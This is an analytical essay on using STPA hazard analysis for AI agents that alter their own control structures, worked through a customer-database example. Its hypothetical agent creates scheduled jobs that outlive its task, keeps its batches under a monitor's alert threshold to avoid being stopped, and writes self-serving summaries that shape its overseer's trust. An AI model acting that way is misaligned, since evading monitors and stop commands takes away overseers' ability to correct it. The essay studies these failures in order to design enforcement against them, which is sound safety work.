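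In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents, without running any language models. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread, and so did using more agents, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels. In STPA terms, removing a label is another control action, and it can be unsafe while the data is still sensitive.

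### Narrow tasks and open markets

Doshi and colleagues consider only task-specific agents because they think a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements. Hong, She and colleagues found some support for this in 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents gave the agent concrete rules for all its tasks, while 5 of the 25 for domain-specific agents did. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what companies need, but rules are clearly easier to write for an agent that only manages airline bookings than for one that can use a whole computer.

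Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, try to avoid this restriction. They studied instruction files for coding agents in 64 software projects and found that 74% of the policies a system could observe depended on details of the project or task. For example, a system can't enforce "run the tests before committing" until someone knows which command runs the tests. Their system lets the agent write such rules, but the agent can't weaken rules that a higher authority loaded before it started. Only those earlier rules carry a safety guarantee, because a compromised agent could write useless rules. A company that wants guarantees still has to decide in advance what the agent must never do.

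Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself, but would need another reason to trust labels in an open market, where agents might find their own tools. They suggest accepting tools only from trusted vendors or requiring the labels to be certified, and hope that developers will eventually be able to verify some labels against a tool's code.

Today's public tools are far from this standard. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 sampled tools had no safety annotations. An annotation may also be wrong, which matters because the software running an agent may automatically approve tools marked as read-only (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A company also can't count on the tool's server to catch a mistake. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about nine in ten destructive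 tools in its sample have no confirmation step on the server.

*SMCP* (2026) proposes a registry that admits only verified and traceable participants. A company could then identify who supplied a tool, but a known supplier can still mislabel the tool.

### When enforcement keeps the diagram valid

Security engineers call a program that enforces such rules a reference monitor. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) lists the usual requirements: nothing can bypass the monitor, it resists tampering, and it is small or structured enough for people to evaluate. For a control structure to stay as drawn, the monitor must check every action that matters, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor, and the labels must be accurate.

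The table gives one way each condition could fail for each kind of structure change. It uses the earlier customer database example, with its engineer (E), permission service (P), agent (A), database (D) and monitor (M), and the added assumption that P also checks A's tool calls.

| Structure change | P misses an action that matters | A can alter P | A label is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New actuator:** A creates a scheduled job | A script that A runs creates the job | The job has administrator rights over P | A tool marked "read-only" also creates jobs |
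| **New sensor:** A reads M's alerts | E pastes the alerts into a task | An alert contains a password for P | The alerts are marked as ordinary records |
| **Influence:** A writes summaries for E | P checks tool calls but not the text of summaries | E loosens P's rules because of a misleading summary | E marks an unreliable summary as trusted |

**New actuators** are the easiest to block. If A's only tool changes customer records, A cannot directly create a scheduled job. But if A can run scripts, P has to monitor more than the tool call. Zheng and colleagues therefore enforce rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can also observe programs that the agent starts. This slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and a more demanding test by up to 8.4%.

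But the system's scheduler normally starts a scheduled job itself, so the job may not be among the processes descended from the agent. Stopping A from registering jobs is safer. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its enforcement, which doesn't cover an agent writing to a shared file that another process then acts on.

P can also see an action without recognising what it does. If the company stores its list of scheduled jobs in D, A can create a job by changing a record, which is what its tool is for. The analyst has to know that some records work as commands, and label those records differently.

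New sensors are harder to block because developers often treat reading as harmless. Kolluri and colleagues always permit tool calls that have no significant consequences. Reading untrusted data restricts what their agent can do next, but reading trusted data doesn't. A company would probably trust its own monitor's alerts. If A must not learn how M detects mistakes, P needs a rule against A reading the alerts, even when A takes no further action.

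An agent can influence a controller through outputs that the rules allow. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, explicitly leaves out rules about what an agent may say. Hong, She and colleagues found that fixed checks couldn't enforce requirements such as not making up information. P can confirm that A sent a summary to E, but not that the summary is fair.

The confirmation tier makes this more serious because it refers the hardest decisions to a person whose information may come from the agent. Hong, She and colleagues include fixed response templates among their checks, and the company could partly solve the problem by using one, instead of text written by A, to show E which records changed and which task each change belonged to. A could then no longer leave out a change, but E would still need to judge whether the changes were sensible.

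### Analysing the enforcer

Defenders of enforcement can reply that P is another controller. It permits an action, refuses it or refers it to E, and the analyst can ask STPA's four questions about each response. *Kairos* (2026) explains that some mistakes by such a program are hard to avoid because whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through.

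Hong and colleagues' 2025 work on deriving controllers from hazard analysis shows how the reply works in practice. They analysed an app that recommends hiking trails. A language model suggested possibilities for the analysis, and people chose among them. The analysis began with 20 stakeholders and 145 losses and produced 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. To address one of these, the lack of monitoring, they added a dashboard and an operator to watch it.

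They then applied STPA to the new control structure and found that nothing ensured the operator would check the dashboard or keep responding after many false alarms. Their solution included automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a colleague who checks in with the operator every month. But that colleague could also forget, and so could anyone added to check on the colleague.

One way to stop this regress is to end the chain of checks with a program simple enough for people to inspect. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* links each safety constraint on its hazard analysis tool to readable code that enforces it. The tool won't email a report that contains validation errors unless an engineer overrides the block and records a reason. It also stores a digital fingerprint of its governing rules, so an auditor can detect a silent change.

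Zheng and colleagues assume that the operating system kernel is secure, and their system doesn't check whether the rules loaded before the agent starts are the right ones. Taking the kernel and the rules as given is sensible for the technical part, because the agent can't change either and engineers can test both without predicting what the agent will do.

On the human side, the regress ends with whoever can change the rules, which in the example is E. If E sets a bad rule, P will correctly enforce it, and analysing P more thoroughly won't prevent this. Before giving A more access, E needs information that A can't shape, such as M's alerts or a direct comparison of the records.

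## The view that a design-time analysis cannot bound such an agent

A company that enforces a control structure still needs someone to decide which actions to check. Sceptics doubt that any analyst can do this well enough before an agent starts work. Their case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A loss scenario appears in an STPA only if an analyst thinks of it.
2. A capable agent may find ways to cause a loss that the analyst did not think of.
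3. A finished STPA table therefore does not show that the paths missing from it are safe.

People who use STPA accept the first premise. Barrett and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard or every path to loss of control. In an undated lecture, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson says that engineers cannot anticipate all the ways the parts of a complex system may interact. She claims that STPA finds more of the "unknown unknowns" than older methods do, but not that it finds them all.

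The second premise separates agents from other complex systems. Analysts miss scenarios in every large system, but an agent, unlike a valve, may try one route after another until it finishes a task. In the customer database example, if the permission service (P) refuses a repair by the agent (A), A might try a script, then another tool, then a request to another agent. The analyst had to think of every such route, even though A needs only one to work. The STPA studies of agents don't test this premise, because none of them compared an analyst's list with what a working agent later did.

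The argument counts against a company that presents a finished table as proof that its agent is safe, but much less against one that uses the table to find and fix faults. It doesn't imply that the agent is dangerous or that the analysis was a waste of time. Leveson might well agree with the conclusion, since her lecture says the goal is to design and operate a safe system, not to predict how likely a loss is or provide assurance after the fact.

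In the self-published paper *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues more broadly that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios at design time, and that this assumption no longer holds when AI components change their behaviour during operation. He also points out that the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables, for example, have more than a million combinations.

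That figure overstates the analyst's work, because one hazardous context in an STPA table can cover many states. Harel's main example doesn't show a limit of STPA either. In 2001, near Kandahar, someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit that held the position of a Taliban target. The unit reset, and its own position replaced the target's. STPA analysts routinely look for this kind of mismatch between what a controller believes and what is true, and Harel doesn't report that any of them had missed this one.

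As a remedy, Harel proposes that engineers describe a limited number of normal scenarios and that the system treat any departure from them as a warning. If the system could not tell which scenario applied, it would allow only cautious actions. Such a system could catch some problems that nobody had listed. But someone still has to describe normal operation in advance, and a nightly job that makes the same kinds of change as A might look normal. Harel acknowledges that the proposal depends on well-written scenarios and still needs formal development and testing.

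### How far analysts agree

If analysts could reliably find everything, two competent ones working on the same system would produce much the same list. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) note in *Four studies, two methods, one accident* that researchers rarely assess the reliability and validity of such methods, although both matter when choosing one.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other systems-based methods. They measured whether each analyst got the same results when repeating an analysis, and how well those results matched a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. If an analyst finds a risk in the second analysis that they missed in the first, their first list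 was incomplete.

The closest evidence on whether different analysts agree concerns CAST, an accident investigation method that, like STPA, is based on STAMP. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Salmon reports on 30 expert analysts who spent 180 hours using CAST and two other methods. Measures of the analysts' consistency and their agreement with one another showed weak to moderate positive correlations for all three methods. Explaining a past accident should be easier than foreseeing one, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement from STPA.

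Other comparisons favour STPA. McCormack and Read's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* compared four methods on an invented workplace and scored each against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the best overall score. However, only one analyst used each method, so the result may be due as much to the analyst as to STPA.

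Leveson also describes a test by EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. Independent expert teams analysed the design of a nuclear plant's safety system with fault trees and other established methods, while two students spent two weeks on an STPA. Afterwards, the teams learned that a plant with this design had already had a very serious event. Only the STPA had found the scenario. This is good evidence that STPA finds things other methods miss. But the test checked the analyses against only one known event, so it doesn't show how many scenarios the students missed among those that have yet to happen.

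One practical response is to combine the results of several analysts. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, studied another of the methods that Hulme and colleagues tested. Individual participants performed poorly, but pooling their analyses significantly improved validity. Experts also found that some of the apparent false alarms might be credible risks. The reference list had gaps too, so analysts in studies of this kind may be marked down for noticing something the list left out.

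The overlap between two analyses can be used to estimate roughly how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose two teams each find 20 loss scenarios for A, and 10 appear on both lists, so together they have found 30. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If the teams worked independently and all scenarios were equally easy to find, this suggests that the second team found about half of all the scenarios. The total would then be about 40, with 10 still missing. In practice, both teams will tend to miss the same difficult scenarios, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also applies only to A as it was when they analysed it. If A later gains a new tool, the two lists can't be used to estimate how many scenarios the tool has added.

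### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Even if an analyst found every path, the controllers might not have enough ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

Ashby explains the law as a game played on a table. One player, the disturbance, chooses a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby also requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes.

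Suppose there are eight disturbances and four responses. The regulator may be able to produce the same outcome for the first four disturbances, but only by using a different response each time. By the fifth, it has no unused response left, so it has to accept a new outcome. Each outcome can cover at most four disturbances, and the regulator can at best hold the outcomes to 8 ÷ 4 = 2. If the disturbances grow to 16 and the responses stay at four, the best it can do is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

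V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits, the two cases are 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2.

Sceptics can apply this to agents. The disturbances are the kinds of damage that A can do to the database (D), and the responses are what the engineer (E) can do about them. When A gains new ways of acting, the number of disturbances can rise while E's options stay the same.

The numbers apply only if the condition about columns holds, and real responses often break it. If E restores last night's backup, the records return to the same state whichever of the 16 kinds of damage A did. Ashby allows for this by noting that if each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses.

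| Disturbances | Responses | Times each outcome appears in a column (*k*) | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

E can therefore make up for A's new abilities by gaining more responses or by having responses that work against several kinds of damage at once. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who must watch and parry each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of many different blows to almost nothing without the tortoise having to anticipate them. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later restatement, subtracts a separate term for such passive protection.

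Whether an agent that gains an actuator meets Ashby's condition depends on how the actuator affects E's existing responses. If A gets a second tool for changing records, restoring the backup still works, and the minimum need not rise. If A creates a scheduled job that runs again after the backup is restored, the same response leads to a different result. A might also gain access to the backups, which would take a response away from E.

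The law also takes the table as given. Ashby describes it as the hard external world that a regulator has to take for granted, and his proof doesn't cover rows that appear during the game. An agent with new actuators adds such rows, and E can't choose a suitable response to a disturbance she has never heard of, so Ashby's figures are too optimistic for her. Ashby's regulator also sees each disturbance before it responds. If M's alert reaches E late, or never, she will do worse than the minimum.

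In another respect they may overstate the loss of control, because the law counts outcomes regardless of severity. Four harmless outcomes would be better for the company than a single disastrous one, so a rise from two to four doesn't by itself mean that anyone has lost control.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is a limited tautology, not an empirical truth, and that designers who treat it as empirical may miss options for effective control. Ashby had already conceded much of this, writing that the law does not depend on experiment and is a statement about how a rectangular table can be arranged. Dewhurst's warning about missed options applies here, because someone who remembered only the 16 and the 4 might give E more alerts and buttons when a good backup would help more. The law doesn't prove that an agent with new actuators is uncontrollable,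 but it gives the company a reason to prefer safeguards that work without anyone identifying what the agent did.

### Constraints that name no path

Defenders of STPA have a strong reply: its hazards don't specify the path that leads to them. One listed hazard is that D is open to changes no current task calls for. It was listed before anyone thought of a scheduled job, yet it describes the job's effect. The hazard remains valid even if the analysis missed that scenario, and a mechanism that enforces the matching constraint may still block it.

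Leveson's lecture illustrates this with Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges by making them spin too fast. A security team would usually ask how such software could get in, and the list of answers is long and growing. Leveson starts from the hazard instead. The constraint is that the centrifuges must never spin above their maximum speed, and the unsafe control action is a command to speed up when they are already at that maximum. One possible cause is that a fault or deliberate deception makes the controller underestimate their speed. The possible safeguards she lists include a mechanical limiter. With one in place, the engineers don't need to know who sent the command or how the intruder got in.

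The limiter works like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's example. It gives the same result for every excessive speed command, so an attacker gains nothing by finding new ways to send one. This is a real answer to the completeness argument, because the limiter protects the system even against paths that nobody thought of.

The answer covers only paths that lead through the hazard the analyst named. A speed limiter would not stop an intruder who damaged the centrifuges with excess pressure. The defender therefore still needs a complete list of hazards, though this is far easier to aim for than a complete list of scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues' study of a coding agent had eight hazards and about 250 proposed scenarios. A company's managers could debate eight hazards in a meeting and would have a fair chance of noticing a missing one.

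### When the agent can influence the enforcer

A constraint has no effect unless something enforces it, and few constraints on an AI agent can be enforced by anything like the mechanical limiter. Most depend on a program or a person to assess what is happening.

Leveson gives an example of software enforcing a sensible constraint with incorrect information. The Airbus A320 has software that prevents pilots from activating the thrust reversers in the air. When an A320 landed at Warsaw, hydroplaning and other factors caused the software to treat the aircraft as still airborne. The pilots couldn't activate the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

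At Warsaw, nothing was trying to change the information the software relied on. But an agent may supply some of the information its enforcer relies on, as A does when it writes summaries for E. The protection a constraint gives then depends on what information the enforcer needs. The three constraints below would all help to protect D.

| Constraint | Enforcer | What A might influence | Protection against unforeseen paths |
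|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 500 records may change in a day | A counter inside D | Nothing, if only E can alter the counter | Good, but up to 500 wrong changes a day still get through |
| Records may change only while a task is open | P, which reads a list of tasks | The list, if A can open tasks or delay closing them | Good until A can edit the list |
| Changed records must be correct | E, who compares them with customers' requests | The comparison, if A prepares it | Good only if E checks the requests herself |

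The counter works because every change to a record ends at D, whether it comes from A, a scheduled job or another agent that A asked for help. But the counter is the crudest of the three. It would let through a single wrong record, even if that record could cause someone to lose a service. A constraint that records must be correct comes much closer to what the company cares about, but enforcing it takes judgement and information, the things A is best placed to influence.

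The top-down reply is therefore most convincing when every path to a hazard passes through one point, where something can check a simple condition without relying on the agent. A limit on payments from a company's bank account might be such a condition. Protecting a trade secret is harder, because A could reveal it in an email, a log file or a code comment. If the hazard is that E comes to trust A too much, there is no point at which a check could prevent it.

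Sceptics can also make the same argument about the enforcer. To claim that only E can alter the counter, an analyst must rule out every path by which A might reach it, and could miss one. Keeping the counter simple reduces this problem, but only a physical device like the limiter, which no software command can adjust, comes close to removing it.

In her lecture, Leveson lists autonomy among the new sources of accidents, and her examples include self-driving vehicles, but she doesn't discuss machine learning or a controlled process that can change the limits on itself. The Stuxnet example supports using a limiter that the intruder can't reach, but not one that the agent maintains.

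### When no control structure would work

People might be unable to keep any enforcer out of the reach of a sufficiently capable AI. Barrett and colleagues consider this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and for more capable systems. If such a system were uncontrollable, in theory or in practice, nobody could build an effective control structure for it. They say that modelling one could still help designers understand that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

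This answer is stronger than it may first appear, because an incomplete analysis is much more reliable when it finds a design unsafe than when it finds one safe. Showing that a design is safe requires ruling out every path to a loss, which the completeness argument says nobody can do by listing them, but one path is enough to show that a design is unsafe, whatever others the analyst missed. Suppose the company plans to let A choose its own tasks, write E's summaries, filter M's alerts and manage the backups. An analyst who draws this will soon see that everything E knows about A comes through A. E then lacks an independent way to find out what state the system is in, which is one of the basic conditions for controlling it.

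However, a finding of this kind shows only that one design fails, and the analyst may not have thought of a better one. To conclude that a system is uncontrollable in principle, designers would need something closer to a proof. They could get one from Ashby's law if they knew every disturbance and response, but with a highly capable AI they wouldn't. A company deciding whether to go ahead may not need such a proof, since it can reasonably refuse to build a system that nobody has shown how to control, even if a way might exist.

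Barrett and colleagues say their framework isn't meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. This is in slight tension with their suggestion that modelling could show a system should not be built. The two claims are compatible if the analysis provides a reason and someone else makes the decision.

Two cases in Leveson's lecture show how much that decision matters. Shortly before the US missile defence system was due to be deployed, two people unfamiliar with it spent five months analysing it with STPA. They found so many ways it could launch an interceptor by accident that deployment was put off for six months. In the other case, two Navy escort vessels with automatic positioning had collided with each other twice during tests. An STPA found scenarios that the official analysis had missed, but those responsible for the vessels did not act on the findings, saying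 their existing method had worked well for 40 years. Within two months of entering service, one of the vessels ran into a submarine, in a scenario the STPA had identified.

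## Whether a structure change can be written as an unsafe control action

Barrett and colleagues have the analyst finish the control structure before looking for unsafe control actions, so the table of those actions has no row for anything an agent changes afterwards. But creating a new path to a database is itself an action, and an analyst could enter it in the table before the agent takes it. If that works, STPA needs no new theory to cover agents that change their own control loops.

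None of the STPA studies of AI agents works this out. The derivation below is original, and nobody has tried it on a working system. It uses the customer database example, in which an engineer (E) directs an agent (A), a permission service (P) controls A's access, A changes the database (D), and a monitor (M) reports the changes to E.

### Too many structures to list

An analyst can treat a control structure as a directed graph. Each controller or process is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can command the second. The original drawing has five nodes and four such arrows: E to A, E to P, P to A, and A to D. M gives no commands, so no arrow starts there.

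Each of the five nodes could have an arrow to any of the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 possible arrows. Each arrow is either present or absent, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible structures. When A creates a scheduled job (J), it adds a sixth node, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible arrows and 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) possible structures.

Most of these are absurd. In half of them, for example, the database can give commands to the engineer. But the count also leaves out what each command does and all feedback. Including feedback arrows would square both figures.

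Nobody can examine a billion structures one at a time, but any structure with five nodes has only 20 possible changes that add or remove one arrow. Asking STPA's four questions about each change gives 80 questions, or 120 with a sixth node. Answering them all is tedious but possible, so it makes more sense to analyse the changes than the structures they lead to.

### A constraint that covers every structure

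Diemert and Weber already treat reconfiguration as a control action when a dedicated managing system carries it out. The same can be done when the agent makes the change itself. Take the action "A creates a job that can change records in D". The controller is A, and what it acts on is the control structure. The four guide phrases then give these cases:

- **Not given:** Some records go wrong every night, and A creates no job to repair them [H-1, wrong or incomplete records].
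- **Given:** A creates the job when E has no way to stop it [H-2, the database is open to changes that no current task calls for].
- **Too early, too late or out of order:** A starts a new version of the job before removing the old one, and each overwrites the other's changes [H-1].
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** The job keeps its access after the task that required it has ended [H-2].

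The second case, written out in full, continues the earlier list:

- UCA-3: A creates a job that can change records in D when E has no command that stops the job [H-2].

Inverting this gives a constraint on A, which must not create such a job unless E can stop it. But nothing in the reasoning depends on J being a scheduled job. The problem would be the same if A started a second agent or left a script running. The analyst can therefore state the constraint for any structure at all: *E must be able to stop every other node that can change D.*

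To check it, the analyst compares two lists.

| Structure | Nodes other than E that can change D | Nodes that E can stop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A creates the job | A | A | Holds |
| After A creates the job | A, J | A | Fails, because E cannot stop J |
| After E gains a command that disables jobs | A, J | A, J | Holds |

This one-sentence constraint rules out a large share of the possible structures. Suppose, for simplicity, that every arrow from E includes a stop command and every arrow into D allows changes. With five nodes, the constraint applies to P, A and M. Each of these may or may not have an arrow from E, and may or may not have an arrow to D. Of the four combinations, only an arrow to D without one from E breaks the constraint, because the node can then change D and E can't stop it. The share of structures that pass is (3/4)^3 = 27/64, or 442,368 of the 1,048,576.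 With J included, the share falls to (3/4)^4 = 81/256, or about 32%. The analyst doesn't have to list these structures, because checking any one of them means looking at only three pairs of arrows, or four with J.

A structure can pass the check and still be unsafe, for example if E can stop everything but has no information about when to do so. Diemert and Weber call a new configuration safe if it neither puts the managed system into a hazardous state nor contributes to one. The constraint on E is weaker because it requires only that someone can still intervene.

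The kind of arrow also matters, because the constraint has to mean that E has a stop command for J that doesn't pass through A. E can give A a task, and A can delete J, so a path already runs from E to J through A. An analyst who looked only for a path would conclude that E can stop the job, even though this path relies on A to carry out the instruction and disappears once E has stopped A, which is when she is most likely to need it.

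A company could automate the check with a test that compares the two lists whenever someone or something registers a new job. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers describe similar tests, called invariant tests, which flag code changes that would alter properties meant to stay fixed, such as limits on file access.

### What must be known before the row can be written

The formal definition of a hazardous control action in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) shows the assumptions behind UCA-3. A hazardous control action has four parts, (SC, T, CA, Co): the source controller, the type ("provided" or "not provided"), the control action and the context.

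In Thomas's simplest example, a train door controller (SC) provides (T) the open-door command (CA) while the train is moving (Co). The context consists of conditions, each pairing a different variable with a value, such as "train motion" with "moving". Timing goes into the context or into extra columns. The four parts together count as hazardous only if they can cause one of the listed hazards.

UCA-3 fits this form. The source is A, the type is "provided", the action is "create a job that can change D", and the context is "E can stop the job" with the value "no". Thomas notes that some systems also need a field for the destination of a command. A structure change needs two such fields, one for the node where the new arrow starts and one for the node it points to.

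With this definition, a program can generate most of the table. The analyst supplies the hazards, the controllers, each controller's actions, the variables relevant to the hazards and the values they can take. The program lists the combinations, and engineers only have to delete the harmless ones because, as Thomas points out, the list already contains every hazardous action. In Thomas's analysis of a nuclear plant, four variables with two values each give 16 contexts for the command to close a steam valve, and closing it is hazardous in nine of them.

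That guarantee covers only what the analyst supplied. If "create a job" isn't among A's actions, no combination will include it, and if J isn't among the controllers, no row will start with J. This is a more exact version of the complaint that STPA works from a fixed drawing. The repair may be small, since UCA-3 needs one more action for A and one more variable.

Thomas derives variables from hazards, so finding the right variable depends less on luck. One of the thesis's examples is a proton therapy machine that might irradiate the wrong part of a patient. The first variable is the area about to be irradiated, which depends on the beam's target and the patient's position, and the patient's position depends on the table's. H-2 can be broken down in the same way. The changes that the database is open to depend on who can change it, for how long, and who can stop them. An analyst who got that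 far would have "who can change the database" as a variable even if nobody knew about J yet.

With two variables, the table of contexts for UCA-3 is short.

| A current task calls for a nightly repair | E can stop the job | Hazardous if A creates the job? | Hazardous if A doesn't create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes, H-1 |
| Yes | No | Yes, H-2 | Yes, H-1 |
| No | Yes | Yes, H-2 | No |
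| No | No | Yes, H-2 | No |

Thomas uses two rules to turn such a table into requirements. If an action causes a hazard in some context, the controller must not provide it there, and if leaving it out causes a hazard, the controller must provide it. Both rules apply in the second row, so A has no safe choice, which Thomas calls a conflict. If A creates the job, nobody can end its changes when the task closes, and if it doesn't, the records go wrong every night. The remedy is to let A create jobs only once E has a command to disable them, which removes both rows where E can't stop the job.

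No row in the original table of 24 combinations could have led to this requirement. The result is modest, but the requirement would be easy to implement and resolves the issue before A has created anything.

### The scheduled job

An analyst using standard STPA could still have found the job in the fourth step, when looking for reasons a command might fail. The analyst would record the case as "E stops A and A halts, but records keep changing". Among the possible causes, Leveson and Thomas list an earlier command that still has an effect. In one of their aircraft scenarios, an automatic controller sends a brake command and nothing happens, because an earlier command had switched the brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses that controller. The earlier command changed what controls the brakes, and this example is in the handbook's basic tutorial. Carlucci and colleagues found leftover processes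 by asking the same kind of question.

An analyst who finds J this way will see it as a reason why stopping A doesn't work, and will probably recommend a better stop command. If the analyst treats creating J as a control action, J is added to the list of controllers, and the analyst also asks when J's own changes would be hazardous. J might run before the backup has finished, or change a record that A is halfway through repairing, and a better stop command wouldn't prevent either.

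*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) has a rule that could lead to the same result. If a controller acts unsafely because of an unsafe command from another controller, the analyst should enter that command in the table and analyse it. The rule concerns commands that a controller receives, and J sends none to E or A, but an analyst could reasonably extend it to any controller discovered while looking for causes.

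The new row, UCA-3, also applies earlier than the constraint Carlucci and colleagues wrote for leftovers, which takes effect only if the agent used permissions beyond its task and losses have occurred. Suppose A had permission to create jobs and a task called for one. If J kept running after the task ended, their constraint, as worded, would not apply. UCA-3 applies as soon as A creates a job that E can't stop.

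UCA-3 still depends on how the job is created. A could ask one of E's colleagues to set it up, in which case A would not have created it. The general constraint is better here because it concerns who can change D, however they got that access. Checking it will reveal J as long as D has a complete list of who can write to it. If J used A's password, the list would show one name for two nodes, and the check would pass.

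### The monitor's alerts

The harm from a new source of information is less obvious. Suppose M alerts E only when more than 50 records change within a minute, and E has twice stopped A after such an alert. A starts reading the alerts, works out the threshold, and from then on makes its repairs in batches of 40 so that it can finish its tasks without interruption. M no longer alerts E to large repairs, so if one of them is wrong, the errors stay in the database.

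Reading isn't a control action in STPA, so the table has no row for it, but it does have a row for P granting A access. When a command has a parameter, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider whether its value could be too high, too low or in the wrong direction. Analysts can treat what P grants access to as a parameter, and a grant that includes the alerts then gives too much access. The third step of standard STPA can therefore catch this change if P controls access to the alerts.

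If structure changes aren't written as unsafe control actions, the analyst has to find them among the causes. For security, Leveson and Thomas suggest also asking how someone could intercept feedback or disclose it to an adversary. That question fits well, but an analyst who thinks of A as an ordinary component won't ask it about A. Thomas's tutorial offers the more neutral prompt that a controller with correct feedback may still act unsafely because it also received something else that made the action look reasonable.

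If "A gains a source of information" is listed as a control action, the analyst has to examine every feedback path, including those that P doesn't guard. A matching constraint would bar any node that can change D from reading the alerts E uses to check D. This constraint holds until A reads the alerts.

A company might decide against it, because A could also use the alerts to correct its own mistakes. Developers of AI models seem divided on a similar question. According to the documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, developers don't tell a model where the gaps in its monitoring are, but some coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards.

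The constraint also doesn't cover a case where A learns about the threshold through an existing connection. In the original drawing, A already receives E's stop commands. A could infer roughly where the threshold is from the fact that these commands always follow large batches, without reading any alerts. This adds no arrow to the drawing, so there is no structure change to write as an unsafe control action.

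### The summaries

In the third change, A begins to write the summaries of its own work that E uses to set access rules. These summaries are feedback in STPA, so the fourth step can cover an incomplete summary that leads E to allow access to records no task needs.

To put the change in the table, the analyst needs to know who made it. If E gave A the job of writing summaries, the table already includes the action, because E assigns tasks to A. The new row would be "E assigns the summaries to A when she has no other information for setting access rules [H-2]". An analyst could then write a constraint for all structures that, for every node that can change D, E must have information about that node that doesn't come through it.

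The constraint holds before A writes the summaries, because M reports to E independently. It still holds afterwards, because the arrow from M to E is in the same place and M sends the same alerts. But E now finds the summaries easier to read and has stopped opening the alerts, so in effect everything she knows about A comes from A. The check therefore passes a structure it was meant to reject.

The problem is that an arrow in the graph shows only that information can reach E, not that she uses it. The analyst could add another kind of arrow to show what E relies on, but reliance is a matter of degree. E might check the alerts every day in March, twice a week in April and hardly ever by June. Nobody gives a command when this becomes dangerous, and it would be hard to say which day that happens.

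### When the approach works

A structure change can be written as an unsafe control action, then, but only under three conditions:

1. **The change must pass through a channel that the model contains.** In Thomas's terms, the source and the action must be in the sets that the analyst supplied. "A creates a job" meets this condition if the model includes A's access to the scheduler. Carlucci and colleagues report that developers recognise the discovery of unmonitored channels by models as a risk, and a change made through such a channel would fail it.
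2. **The model must have a term for that type of change.** The constraint on J needs separate labels for "can change" and "can stop". STPA's own vocabulary has grown in this way. According to Thomas's thesis, early applications did not ask whether an action lasts too long, and the question became part of the method in 2011 after a more systematic procedure had turned up hazardous actions that earlier analyses missed.
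3. **Someone must be able to observe the change.** Thomas points out that a controller can avoid a hazardous action only if its process model includes the variables in the context. Either A or a program that checks A's jobs therefore has to know whether E can stop each one. Developers acknowledge that some ways of evading their monitoring remain open, so they can't take this for granted.

The scheduled job can meet all three conditions. The alerts meet them if P controls access to the alerts, and otherwise only if the company logs who reads what. Influence through summaries fits each condition poorly. The summaries travel along a reporting path that the company approved, so the path alone doesn't show whether a summary informs E or misleads her. The model has no good way to represent how much E relies on the summaries. E is the person best placed to notice the change, but the summaries have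 affected her judgement.

The sceptics' objection about unforeseen paths applies to UCA-3, because an analyst can write "A creates a job" only after thinking of jobs. It applies much less to the constraint on everything that can change D, which also covers a second agent, a forgotten script, or a job that J itself creates. For that constraint, the analyst had to foresee only that something other than A might write to the database. Sceptics would be right to add that someone must instead keep a complete list of everything that can write to the database.

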